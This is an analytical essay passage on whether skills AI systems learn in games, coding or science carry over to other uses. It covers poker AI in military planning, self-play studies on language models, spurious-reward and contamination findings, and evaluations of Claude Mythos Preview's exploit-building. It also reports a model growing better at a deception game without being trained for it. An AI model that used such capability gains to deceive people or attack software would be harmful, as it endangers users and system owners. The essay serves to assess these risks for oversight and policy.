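R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. If the totals are equal, the predicted chance is one half, and it rises towards 1 as R₁ increases relative to R₂. The researchers compare the formula to the Elo system for rating chess players, in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. The agent meanwhile trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's output instead of a score.

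Human feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to make a comparison, and most of the Atari and robot tasks needed no more than five hours of their time. With about an hour of feedback, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious scoring formula.

Atari games were useful here mainly for measuring performance. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) explains that each game has a known true score. Researchers could hide it from the agent and check afterwards how well the agent had done. They could also use the score to generate artificial preferences, which made experiments faster.

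OpenAI later applied the procedure to language models, including InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. People compared written answers instead of video clips, and OpenAI used PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five and Dactyl, to train the language models on the predicted rewards. Christiano and Leike, who helped invent the procedure, also worked on InstructGPT. OpenAI did not reuse the Atari agents themselves. The language models already had most of their knowledge from pre-training, and preference learning made them better at following instructions.

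### Poker and military planning

The clearest move towards high-stakes use began with poker. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em. Poker players can't see each other's cards, but a program that bet only on strong hands would soon reveal when it had one, so it has to bluff unpredictably.

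Programs of this kind compute their strategy through counterfactual regret minimization, a form of self-play. After each simulated hand, the program goes back over its decisions and works out what every alternative would have earned. For each action a, it updates a running total:

R(a) ← R(a) + u(a) − u

Here u(a) is the expected payoff from choosing a, and u is the expected payoff from the strategy the program was using. Actions with high totals, called regrets, become more likely in later hands. Over many hands of a two-player game, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The program learns to bluff through this process, without anyone programming it to do so.

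Sandholm told Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, that the algorithms work for "any imperfect information game", and gave business negotiation, cybersecurity and military strategy as examples. Early in 2018 he founded Strategy Robot to adapt his laboratory's technology for government. That August the company received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*.

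The contract database HigherGov records a later $2.7 million Air Force award that ran from December 2020 to August 2022. Its summary says Strategy Robot had been working on an Air Force planning problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff since November 2018, and proposes extending that work to more general problems. Sandholm declined to discuss details of the company's projects, according to i-HLS's *New Poker Partner for US Military*. The contracts show that the armed forces paid for the methods, but they don't establish whether any commander relied on them.

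In 2019 Sandholm and Brown, who had by then joined Facebook, presented Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) states that the poker-specific code written with Facebook "will not be applied to defense applications". A Facebook spokesperson told Quartz that defence had been "front and center" in the Libratus work, and that the company wanted people to know its position.

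The promise not to reuse code covered very little. The university's statement adds that Pluribus incorporates large parts of the laboratory's earlier technology and code, which Sandholm's companies had exclusively licensed and Strategy Robot was applying to defence and intelligence. Sandholm told Quartz that the code added for Pluribus was useless for anything except poker, but the underlying concepts applied widely. Facebook AI (2019) likewise described the techniques as not specific to poker. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reported that Sandholm's companies might use the new multiplayer methods for military clients. A ban on reusing code can't prevent that, because the methods are in a published paper and their inventor runs the company that wants to use them.

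Whether poker was a purely benign setting is also debatable. The Army and the National Science Foundation funded the mathematical modelling behind Pluribus, and Facebook funded the poker work, according to the U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* (2019). The military was therefore interested from the start, and the list of funders showed it.

### How much AlphaFold owes to AlphaGo

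Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, makes much larger claims for games. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), published ten years after the match in Seoul, he presents AlphaGo as the start of the modern era in AI and credits it with opening the way to scientific breakthroughs. His leading example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

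AlphaFold's technique has little in common with AlphaGo's. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* describes how DeepMind trained AlphaFold on amino acid sequences and on protein structures that laboratories had already determined. It learned from known answers, much as an image classifier does, without an opponent, self-play or a tree of moves to search. Dean says that AlphaFold, despite its name, does not seem to be conceptually inherited from AlphaGo. Both systems use deep neural networks, but AlphaGo's type of network came from image recognition.

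Hassabis writes that AlphaGo "demonstrated the potential" of AI for understanding the physical world, and that he knew the technology was ready from the moment his team won. It is believable that the win gave him this confidence, but he doesn't name any component that AlphaFold took from AlphaGo. The two projects also shared some staff. Hassabis and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, co-wrote the main papers on both systems.

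DeepMind may also have carried over a preference for problems with a clear score. John Moult, who co-founded the blind test at which AlphaFold excelled, told Randolph that the company chose protein folding because it could show clearly whether it had succeeded. Confidence, colleagues and a way of choosing problems probably helped AlphaFold, but none of them is a capability that developed inside a game.

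Hassabis's other claims are not all equally well supported. He calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, and both systems do use search and reinforcement learning. He also compares AlphaGo's search for the best move to the way AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, explores possible programs. AlphaEvolve uses language models to suggest changes to a program and keeps the versions that score well. That is a kind of search, but so are many optimisation methods older than AlphaGo, and Dean doesn't count AlphaEvolve as a descendant either. Hassabis adds that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He doesn't say which, so outsiders can't judge how much they contribute.

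### The systems that led nowhere

Anniversary essays start from successes and trace them back to a game. To estimate how often game research leads to serious uses, someone would have to start from a list of game-playing systems and find out what became of each. Failures are harder to find because companies seldom publicize them.

IBM's Watson is the best-known disappointment. It won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Eadicicco wrote in 2017 that people were using it for tasks ranging from diagnosing diseases to online shopping. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, depended on rules of thumb about chess that have little use outside the game. Dactyl itself remained a laboratory demonstration, and by 2021 OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team.

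People have made similar promises about AI for hidden-information games for years. In 2019 Facebook AI suggested that Pluribus's techniques might help with fraud prevention, cybersecurity and harmful content, but warned that they might not work in every multi-agent setting. Facebook had no immediate plans for Pluribus itself, according to Scientific American. In October 2026 researchers from four American universities presented Ataraxos, which learned the board game Stratego by playing 163 million games against itself. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that it beat a four-time world champion 15 games to 1, with four draws. A news item listed by MIT said the system could one day help people make real decisions with hidden information.

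Selection can also hide successes, because a military contractor with a working planning tool or a trading firm with a profitable algorithm has reasons to keep quiet about it. The public record therefore probably overstates how often game research produces useful results in science and engineering, and it may understate how far the research has spread in defence and finance.

### Would the methods have arrived anyway?

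Most of the underlying work predates the famous systems. Christiano and colleagues say that others had already considered their basic approach, and they cite work on learning from human ratings and rankings that goes back to 2011. Their contribution was to make the approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. By 2017, Sandholm had studied automated negotiation for 27 years, but poker for only 12. According to the U.S. Army, the Transportation Security Administration and the Coast Guard were already using earlier Army-funded game theory to schedule their resources before there was a champion poker system.

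Games seem to have mattered more for scale and speed. In an interview quoted in Card Player's *Poker Bot Technology Being Applied By US Military*, Neil Burch, who worked on poker programs at the University of Alberta, said that games make good test problems because their rules are clear and scoring makes evaluation easier. For poker, researchers also had to find algorithms that needed less computing power. Facebook AI estimated that the earlier techniques could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computing power. With the new techniques, training Pluribus's basic strategy would have cost less than $150 at cloud prices.

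Without games, researchers would probably have reached most of these methods later, through robotics, operations research or economics. The most likely exception is search guided by a self-taught network, because both tree search and self-play developed around board games. Even for that method, government restrictions on Go programs in 2016 would mainly have delayed better video compression and faster sorting, and the Army could still have hired Sandholm.

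## Do skills learned in games and simulated worlds carry over inside one model?

In nearly every case in the previous section, people used a method from a game to train a new system, which a regulator could have classified when it appeared. Skill transfer within one model would be harder to notice because no new system appears. Since 2025, several teams have tested for it by training language models on simple games and then giving them unrelated exams. Scores in mathematics, logic and programming rose, sometimes by ten points or more. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the model family, and much of it probably comes from abilities the models already had from pre-training.

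### Agents that could not leave their own game

In the 2010s, researchers mostly trained game agents from scratch on a single game. According to *SIMA 2*, a 2025 technical report by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, such agents largely failed outside their training settings. In 2017, Kansky and colleagues showed that an agent that had mastered the Atari game Breakout played much worse when they moved the paddle up a little or added a wall. Two years later, Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels, and found that agents trained on thousands of levels still did worse on new ones.

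Even the best Go programs had exploitable weaknesses at Go itself. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, an open-source program that plays better than any human. One version of the attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded it, and KataGo usually failed to defend the ring in time. The attacker did not play Go well by ordinary standards. Human experts later learned the method and used it to win without computer help.

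A game-playing agent that can't adapt when its paddle is raised is unlikely to be able to apply its skill to fraud or hacking. The European Commission's decision to treat a chess model as narrow looks reasonable for programs of this kind.

### Why a language model might be different

A language model starts a game with everything it learned in pre-training. It receives a description of the position, writes out its reasoning and then names a move. If it wins, reinforcement learning makes the whole response more likely, including the reasoning. If the model won by listing the possible cases and checking each one, training strengthens that habit in the same parameters that produce its answers to algebra problems.

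*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model that handles images and text, on two games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 × 10 board, and the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it saw two views of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90° or 180°. A correct answer earned 1 point, and correct formatting earned another 0.1. The team generated 36,000 examples for each game, with no equations or worked solutions.

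After the model trained on both games, its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on illustrated mathematics questions, from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry, and from 54.9% to 81.7% on arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks. Its general visual ability stayed about the same. Its combined score on seven Atari games that were not part of the training rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders accounted for about nine-tenths of that increase, while the score on Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

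In a control experiment, the team trained the model on Snake with random moves marked as correct. Its average score across mathematics, geometry and block scenes barely changed, going from 49.1% to 49.4%, while normal Snake training raised it to 62.3%. The improvement therefore depended on rewarding moves that were actually correct. A copy that learned from the same Snake data by supervised training, without trial and error, averaged 47.2%, slightly below the model's score before training.

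Two results weaken the case that Snake itself taught mathematics. The training prompts included advice written by another model, GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Without this advice, Snake training raised the mathematics score by only 0.3 points. The largest improvement, on the block scenes, was also not unique to game training. MM-Eureka, which another team built from a Qwen model of the same size and trained on mathematics, scored 79.3% on those scenes.

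### Self-play on three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaced fixed examples with self-play, in which one model played both sides of a game. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a simplified poker with a three-card deck) and a simple trading game in which the players value resources differently.

Self-play with a single model causes a technical problem. Some positions at the table are better than others, and the model should not get credit for a win that came from moving first. The team therefore compared each result with what a player in that seat usually achieves:

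A = R − b

R is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and b is a running average of R for that game and seat. Training makes a response more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their scores on other tasks fell.

The team tested five models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, it trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Base" models have had only pre-training, and "Instruct" models have also learned to follow instructions.

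| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

All five models improved, but the two Qwen base models gained about 10 points and Meta's Llama gained 2. Octothinker, a Llama model trained further on mathematical text, gained 8. The DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length before the game training, gained only 1.4. Companies also train their commercial models heavily in reasoning, so the DeepSeek result may be a better guide to those models than the Qwen results.

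To find out what carried over, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, and looked for patterns in 35% of games and 45% of solutions. Calculating expected values, or weighing each outcome by its probability, was the most common habit in the games at 78%, but it appeared in only 28% of solutions, which is unsurprising because few mathematics problems require it. The same habits occur in both places, but this doesn't prove that the models learned them from the games, because a model can also learn to split a problem into cases from mathematics textbooks.

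The choice of opponent mattered too. Training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse. A model trained against a fixed opponent, one of Google's Gemini models, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%. But it improved less on the benchmarks than a model trained by self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model trained against Gemini had learned to exploit one opponent's weaknesses.

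### Later attempts to repeat and extend the result

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that rewarding only wins also reinforces tricks that are useless elsewhere, such as remembering that a king beats a queen. They kept SPIRAL's three games but changed the training signal:

A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and set the values of both new terms. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the reasoning uses general ideas that would work outside the game. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn. With both terms included, a win through a narrow trick gets little credit.

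Qwen3-4B-Base improved on all nine benchmarks with this method. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, rose from 67.9% to 77.9%, although the games involved no programming. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20%, but that is only three more correct answers out of 30. The result is also weaker evidence about the effect of games alone than SPIRAL's, because part of the reward came from GPT-4's judgment of which reasoning would transfer.

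Stratagem also reran SPIRAL on the same base model, using SPIRAL's official code. Across the eight shared benchmarks, the rerun gained about 4.4 points on average, less than half of the 10.5 that SPIRAL had reported. About half of the rerun's gain came from Minerva Math, and the score on AMC-23 fell by 5 points. The untrained model's scores also differed between the two studies. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, it scored 73.4% in SPIRAL and 65.8% in Stratagem. That 7.6-point gap is larger than the 4.8-point gain SPIRAL reported on the same test, so differences in test setup can affect scores more than the training does.

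Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *GAMESMITH* whether more games would help. One language model wrote 26 new games, and a model from a different family wrote each game again from the same description. The team rejected any game whose two versions produced different results. Adding SPIRAL's three games made 29 families of games, which the team expanded into 336 variants by changing the rules, the size of the game or just how a position was written down.

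The student model first imitated a larger teacher, Qwen3-32B, which had played the games against itself and written out its reasoning. The student then improved by playing against itself. The team also ran a comparison that earlier studies lacked, in which the same teacher produced the same amount of training text from ordinary logic, tracking and mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on 13 benchmarks.

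| Model | Before | Imitation, ordinary problems | Imitation, games | Games plus self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Imitating the teacher accounted for more than four-fifths of the total gain on every model, and self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. The teacher's written reasoning was essential. Without it, training on the same games and moves left Qwen3-4B-Base at 28.8%, far below its untrained score.

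Games did slightly better than ordinary problems on three models, by 1.7 to 3.3 points, and clearly worse on Mistral-Nemo, by 5.8 points. These results are weak support for a special rule for games. However, a computer can generate unlimited games and score them without human help, so they may become a common part of training even if they teach nothing special.

### Unseen games and generated worlds

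The studies so far used games with short written descriptions. SIMA 2 is an agent that plays commercial 3D video games from the screen image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller general-purpose models, and trained it mainly on recordings of people playing. The team mixed in some of Gemini's original training data to keep the model from losing its other abilities, then finished with reinforcement learning on tasks inside the games.

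The team measured success rates in two games kept out of training: ASKA, in which players build a Viking village, and Minecraft, where the test covered 50 kinds of task. SIMA 2's success rate was over 10% higher than its predecessor's in both games. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks of 26 kinds, compared with two for SIMA 1. People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempt at about 32% of sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team describe the agent as approaching that level, but warn against direct comparison because people failed mostly by running out of time, while the agent failed by exploring badly. Gemini had also been trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft before it played. The team reported no scores for a third unseen game, The Gunk, but got the agent through the first 15 to 20 minutes by giving it instructions.

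SIMA 2 could also act in worlds generated by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces explorable, photorealistic scenes from a description. The team first tested this by having the agent navigate to particular objects. It then let the agent practise in generated city scenes, with one Gemini model setting tasks and another scoring the attempts. Afterwards the agent also did better on most tasks in generated natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The same procedure worked in the game ASKA, where the agent went from passing scores on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks to passing scores on all of them. Gemini's scores served as both the reward and the measure of success, so some of the gain may reflect the agent learning to match Gemini's scoring preferences. As a separate check, the team gave an agent that had practised in ASKA instructions as it played through the game.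 It got further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

All of these results come from virtual worlds. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), calls the agent "a strong path toward application in robotics" and describes navigation and tool use as building blocks for physical assistants. The technical report says only that the skills might eventually extend to the physical world. Neither document describes a test on a robot. A keyboard command to pick up an axe leaves out grip, weight and balance. OpenAI had to vary physical details like these extensively in simulation before the skills its simulated hand learned worked on a real one.

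Game training also weakened some of SIMA 2's other skills, an effect the smaller studies do not show. Compared with the original Gemini model, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower on coding, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions (relative changes, not percentage points). The team calls the losses modest. The effect of game training on other skills may depend on the kind of game and the kind of output. SPIRAL's models wrote out arguments, as they would in an exam, while SIMA 2 mostly learned to produce mouse movements and key presses.

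### New skills or old ones brought out?

A model's score can rise because it has learned something new or because training has made it better at using what it already knew. A base model may know how to solve an equation but ramble, stop early or put the answer in the wrong place. Reinforcement learning can correct such faults quickly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B went from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model probably did not learn most of its mathematics during that run.

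SPIRAL reports a similar result. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of its matches against a Gemini model at Pig Dice, a simple game of chance and risk-taking. After training on three other games, it won 99.8%. But the standard instruction-following version of the model won 97.6% without SPIRAL's training. Most of the gain must therefore come from something that ordinary post-training also provides, such as the ability to answer in a usable format.

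In 2025 Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved greatly on mathematics tests when they were rewarded at random, for formatting alone or even for wrong answers (described in Yan, Li and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026). A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so any ability that appears must already have been in the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random and wrong rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but barely changed or lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's.

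Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes it to contamination, meaning that test questions had leaked into the pre-training data. It also reports that the Qwen base models score much lower when questions are put in the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only recovers the score they had without that format.

Yan and colleagues looked for contamination by showing models the beginning of a test question and checking whether they could complete it from memory. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B showed signs of having memorised questions, while Llama and OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not. In Qwen2.5-Math, certain middle layers seemed to trigger recall of a stored answer, and the researchers could raise or lower the model's reliance on memory by strengthening or weakening particular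 neurons there. On LiveMathBench, a test without known leaks, meaningless rewards produced only a small gain.

Contamination may not explain everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that others had found contamination in the Qwen mathematics models only on certain test sets. The paper points instead to clipping, the limit that PPO and similar algorithms place on each training step. Under random rewards, clipping can change how varied the model's answers are, even though the rewards contain no useful information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the state of the model matters. It trained two snapshots of OLMo-2, saved at different stages of development, on identical answers with identical random rewards. In one comparison, the best final accuracy was 57% for one snapshot and 14% for the other. The snapshots may have started at different accuracies, so these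 figures don't show how much each gained. Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as unsettled.

This matters for the game studies because SPIRAL, Stratagem and GameSmith rely mainly on Qwen3 models, and many of their benchmarks are the ones under suspicion. Yan and colleagues chose MATH-500 and Minerva Math for close study because scores on them shifted most under meaningless rewards. Minerva Math also accounted for half of SPIRAL's gain in the rerun.

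The objection does not invalidate the results. Xie and colleagues' random-label control produced almost no gain, although they ran it on only one model and one game. Scores also rose on general science questions and logic puzzles, for which nobody has shown the same leaks. SPIRAL's collapse against random opponents is weaker evidence than it appears. The rewards were not meaningless, because a model that plays better still wins more often against a random player. A cleaner test would keep the self-play games but assign wins at random.

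GameSmith's imitation stage reached nearly its full effect after about 1,000 recorded games. We would expect such rapid saturation if the recordings mainly showed the student how to use knowledge it already had. Increasing the variety of games helped more than adding recordings. With the number of recordings held fixed, raising the number of game families from 4 to 23 increased average accuracy from 59.1% to 63.5%.

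For mathematics and logic, the evidence suggests that games mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and perhaps strengthen general habits such as working through cases. SIMA 2, by contrast, does seem to have learned from games how to control a character with a keyboard and mouse, although it learned much of this by imitating people. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the training games and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, despite considerable effort to find good prompts.

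Drawing out a hidden ability can still be dangerous, because clear instructions for an attack are equally useful wherever the model learned them. But if the ability comes from pre-training, a developer could draw it out with ordinary exercises as easily as with Snake, and a rule aimed at games would not cover those exercises, which are the more common method.

It is also unclear how long the gains last. None of these teams reports what happened when a developer later trained the improved model for something else. In GameSmith, self-play with SPIRAL's original method briefly raised scores on the new games, usually within the first 40 steps, and then pushed them well below their starting point. Scores were steadier with Li and colleagues' own method.

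### The dangerous skills nobody tested

None of these studies reports, among its main results, whether game training made a model better at fraud, breaking into computers or helping someone build a weapon. The teams wanted to improve reasoning or play, so they tested for those. Google DeepMind says it worked with its responsible-development team and released SIMA 2 only to a small group of academics and game developers, but it reports no safety test results.

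The closest measurement comes from a game called Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to mislead the other. After training on tic-tac-toe, poker and trading, SPIRAL's model won 84.0% of its matches against a Gemini model, up from 49.6%. The ordinary instruction-following version won 75.5% without that training, 8.5 points less than the trained model. The score doesn't separate lying well from spotting lies, and fooling another program in a short game is very different from persuading a pensioner to hand over her savings. Still, training on these games improved a skill close to deception, though nobody set out to teach it.

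The improvement on HumanEval is even further from a dangerous capability, since writing a short function is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. Whether stronger coding leads to stronger hacking is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes from ordinary commercial training.

Anyone with a base model and a set of fraud or hacking tests could run the missing experiment, which is to compare a copy trained on games with one trained on ordinary problems. It would not cost much. Stratagem's training run took about 30 hours of processor time on two data-centre chips, plus roughly $100 for GPT-4's judgements, and SPIRAL's code is public.

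## Can ordinary training in coding or science produce dangerous capabilities?

Ordinary coding work is also a harmless setting, and it matters far more to commercial AI developers than games do because customers pay for it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a general-purpose model had become able to break into widely used software without being deliberately trained to. Later results mostly support this account for large models, but the evidence from smaller models is mixed, and at least one got worse at security after training aimed at coding.

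### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack built on one. Defenders look for vulnerabilities every day to repair them. Exploits are closer to harm, although defenders also write them to prove that a flaw is serious.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model. In one experiment, the models tried to build exploits from flaws Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

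In another test, the models searched about a thousand open-source projects for ways to make programs fail. The team graded each failure from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Across roughly 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6's best result was a single level 3, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully updated programs. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model, shows a smaller improvement on CyberGym, a public benchmark in which models must reproduce known flaws from descriptions.

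| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs fully taken over | 0 | 10 |
| CyberGym flaws reproduced at the first attempt | 67% | 83% |

The 181 exploits did not each use a different flaw. Anthropic later turned the Firefox experiment into a standard test of 250 attempts, and almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws. The test also left out some of the browser's protective layers. Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models when Anthropic removed those two flaws. It could exploit four different flaws in total, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

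A model may also do well on known flaws because it has read about them, so Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview search current software for flaws that nobody had reported. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had tested heavily. The model can't have memorised these answers in the way that some Qwen models may have memorised mathematics questions. Mythos Preview reported thousands of other serious flaws, and expert contractors who checked 198 of the reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

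Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They describe the skills as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. This is plausible, because a programmer fixing a bug has to work out what the code does, guess where it goes wrong and run it to check. An attacker looking for a way into a system needs the same abilities, and so does a model that must work for hours without help.

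### How large the jump was

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, including capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

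AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and it estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. The model's name had not changed, and nothing in the report suggests that its purpose had. A rule based only on declared use would not have triggered another review.

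The simulations were easier than many real targets because no defenders responded to the attack, and the model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, denies that the latest results reflect a sudden jump in capability. The two views are closer than they sound because the trend was already steep, and at the earlier pace a model with Mythos Preview's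 scores would have arrived around November 2026.

Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploit development. It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving selected defenders early access to the model and up to $100 million in credits, so some of the increase may have come from people searching more. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

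The pace of improvement offers some support for Anthropic's explanation. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of security tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. For software engineering, figures from the research organisation METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. We would expect similar rates if security skill came from programming skill. However, developers could have been training models for both, or larger models could have improved at both for some other reason.

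### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Anthropic's statement describes its own training, and outsiders can't inspect the data to check it. The statement also doesn't rule out that the model learned from security material, because a company can avoid setting a model security exercises and still train it on web pages full of security advice, bug reports and repaired code.

Hacking competitions alone have produced many public write-ups about security. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes a project that turned competitors' write-ups of past challenges into 9,464 examples of security work. Training on them raised Qwen3-32B's average score on three sets of challenges from 22.0% to 33.4%. The pre-training data of a general-purpose model probably includes many of the same write-ups. Mythos Preview may therefore have learned much about security from text and needed better coding and persistence mainly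 to apply that knowledge.

Anthropic had also deliberately trained an earlier model for security. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) calls Claude's skill at capture-the-flag challenges a byproduct of developing useful assistants, but it also reports that a small team had worked to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and repairing flaws. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploits. If any of this training carried over to Mythos Preview, the model's skill at attack was closer to what Anthropic had meant to teach than it would otherwise have been.

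A later model, Claude Opus 5, provides better evidence. Anthropic stated in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that it had intentionally avoided training either Opus 5 or its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on security tasks. Opus 5 was still substantially better at them. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 8.8% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%, according to system card figures quoted in the blog post *It was in the system card*. By Anthropic's account, then, security training should not explain the difference. But the company is inferring the cause, and writes in the system card only that any such skill "likely reflects general capability gains".

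Opus 5 did not catch up with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which managed a full Firefox exploit in 88.4% of attempts. Quartz (2026) reported that in Anthropic's test on open-source projects, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 80%, but Opus 5 produced 4 working exploits and Mythos 5 produced 13. General improvement seems to have brought Opus 5 almost level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but only part of the way at exploiting them. The remaining gap could come from Mythos 5's greater overall ability or from security training. Anthropic presumably thought security training made a difference, since it would otherwise have had little reason to keep security tasks out of the Opus models' training.

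Developers can also hold back a model's security skills to some extent. While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing them, according to ITPro. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about the same at security. Opus 5's scores suggest that security skills may not stay behind as general ability keeps rising.

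### When practice at programming does not help

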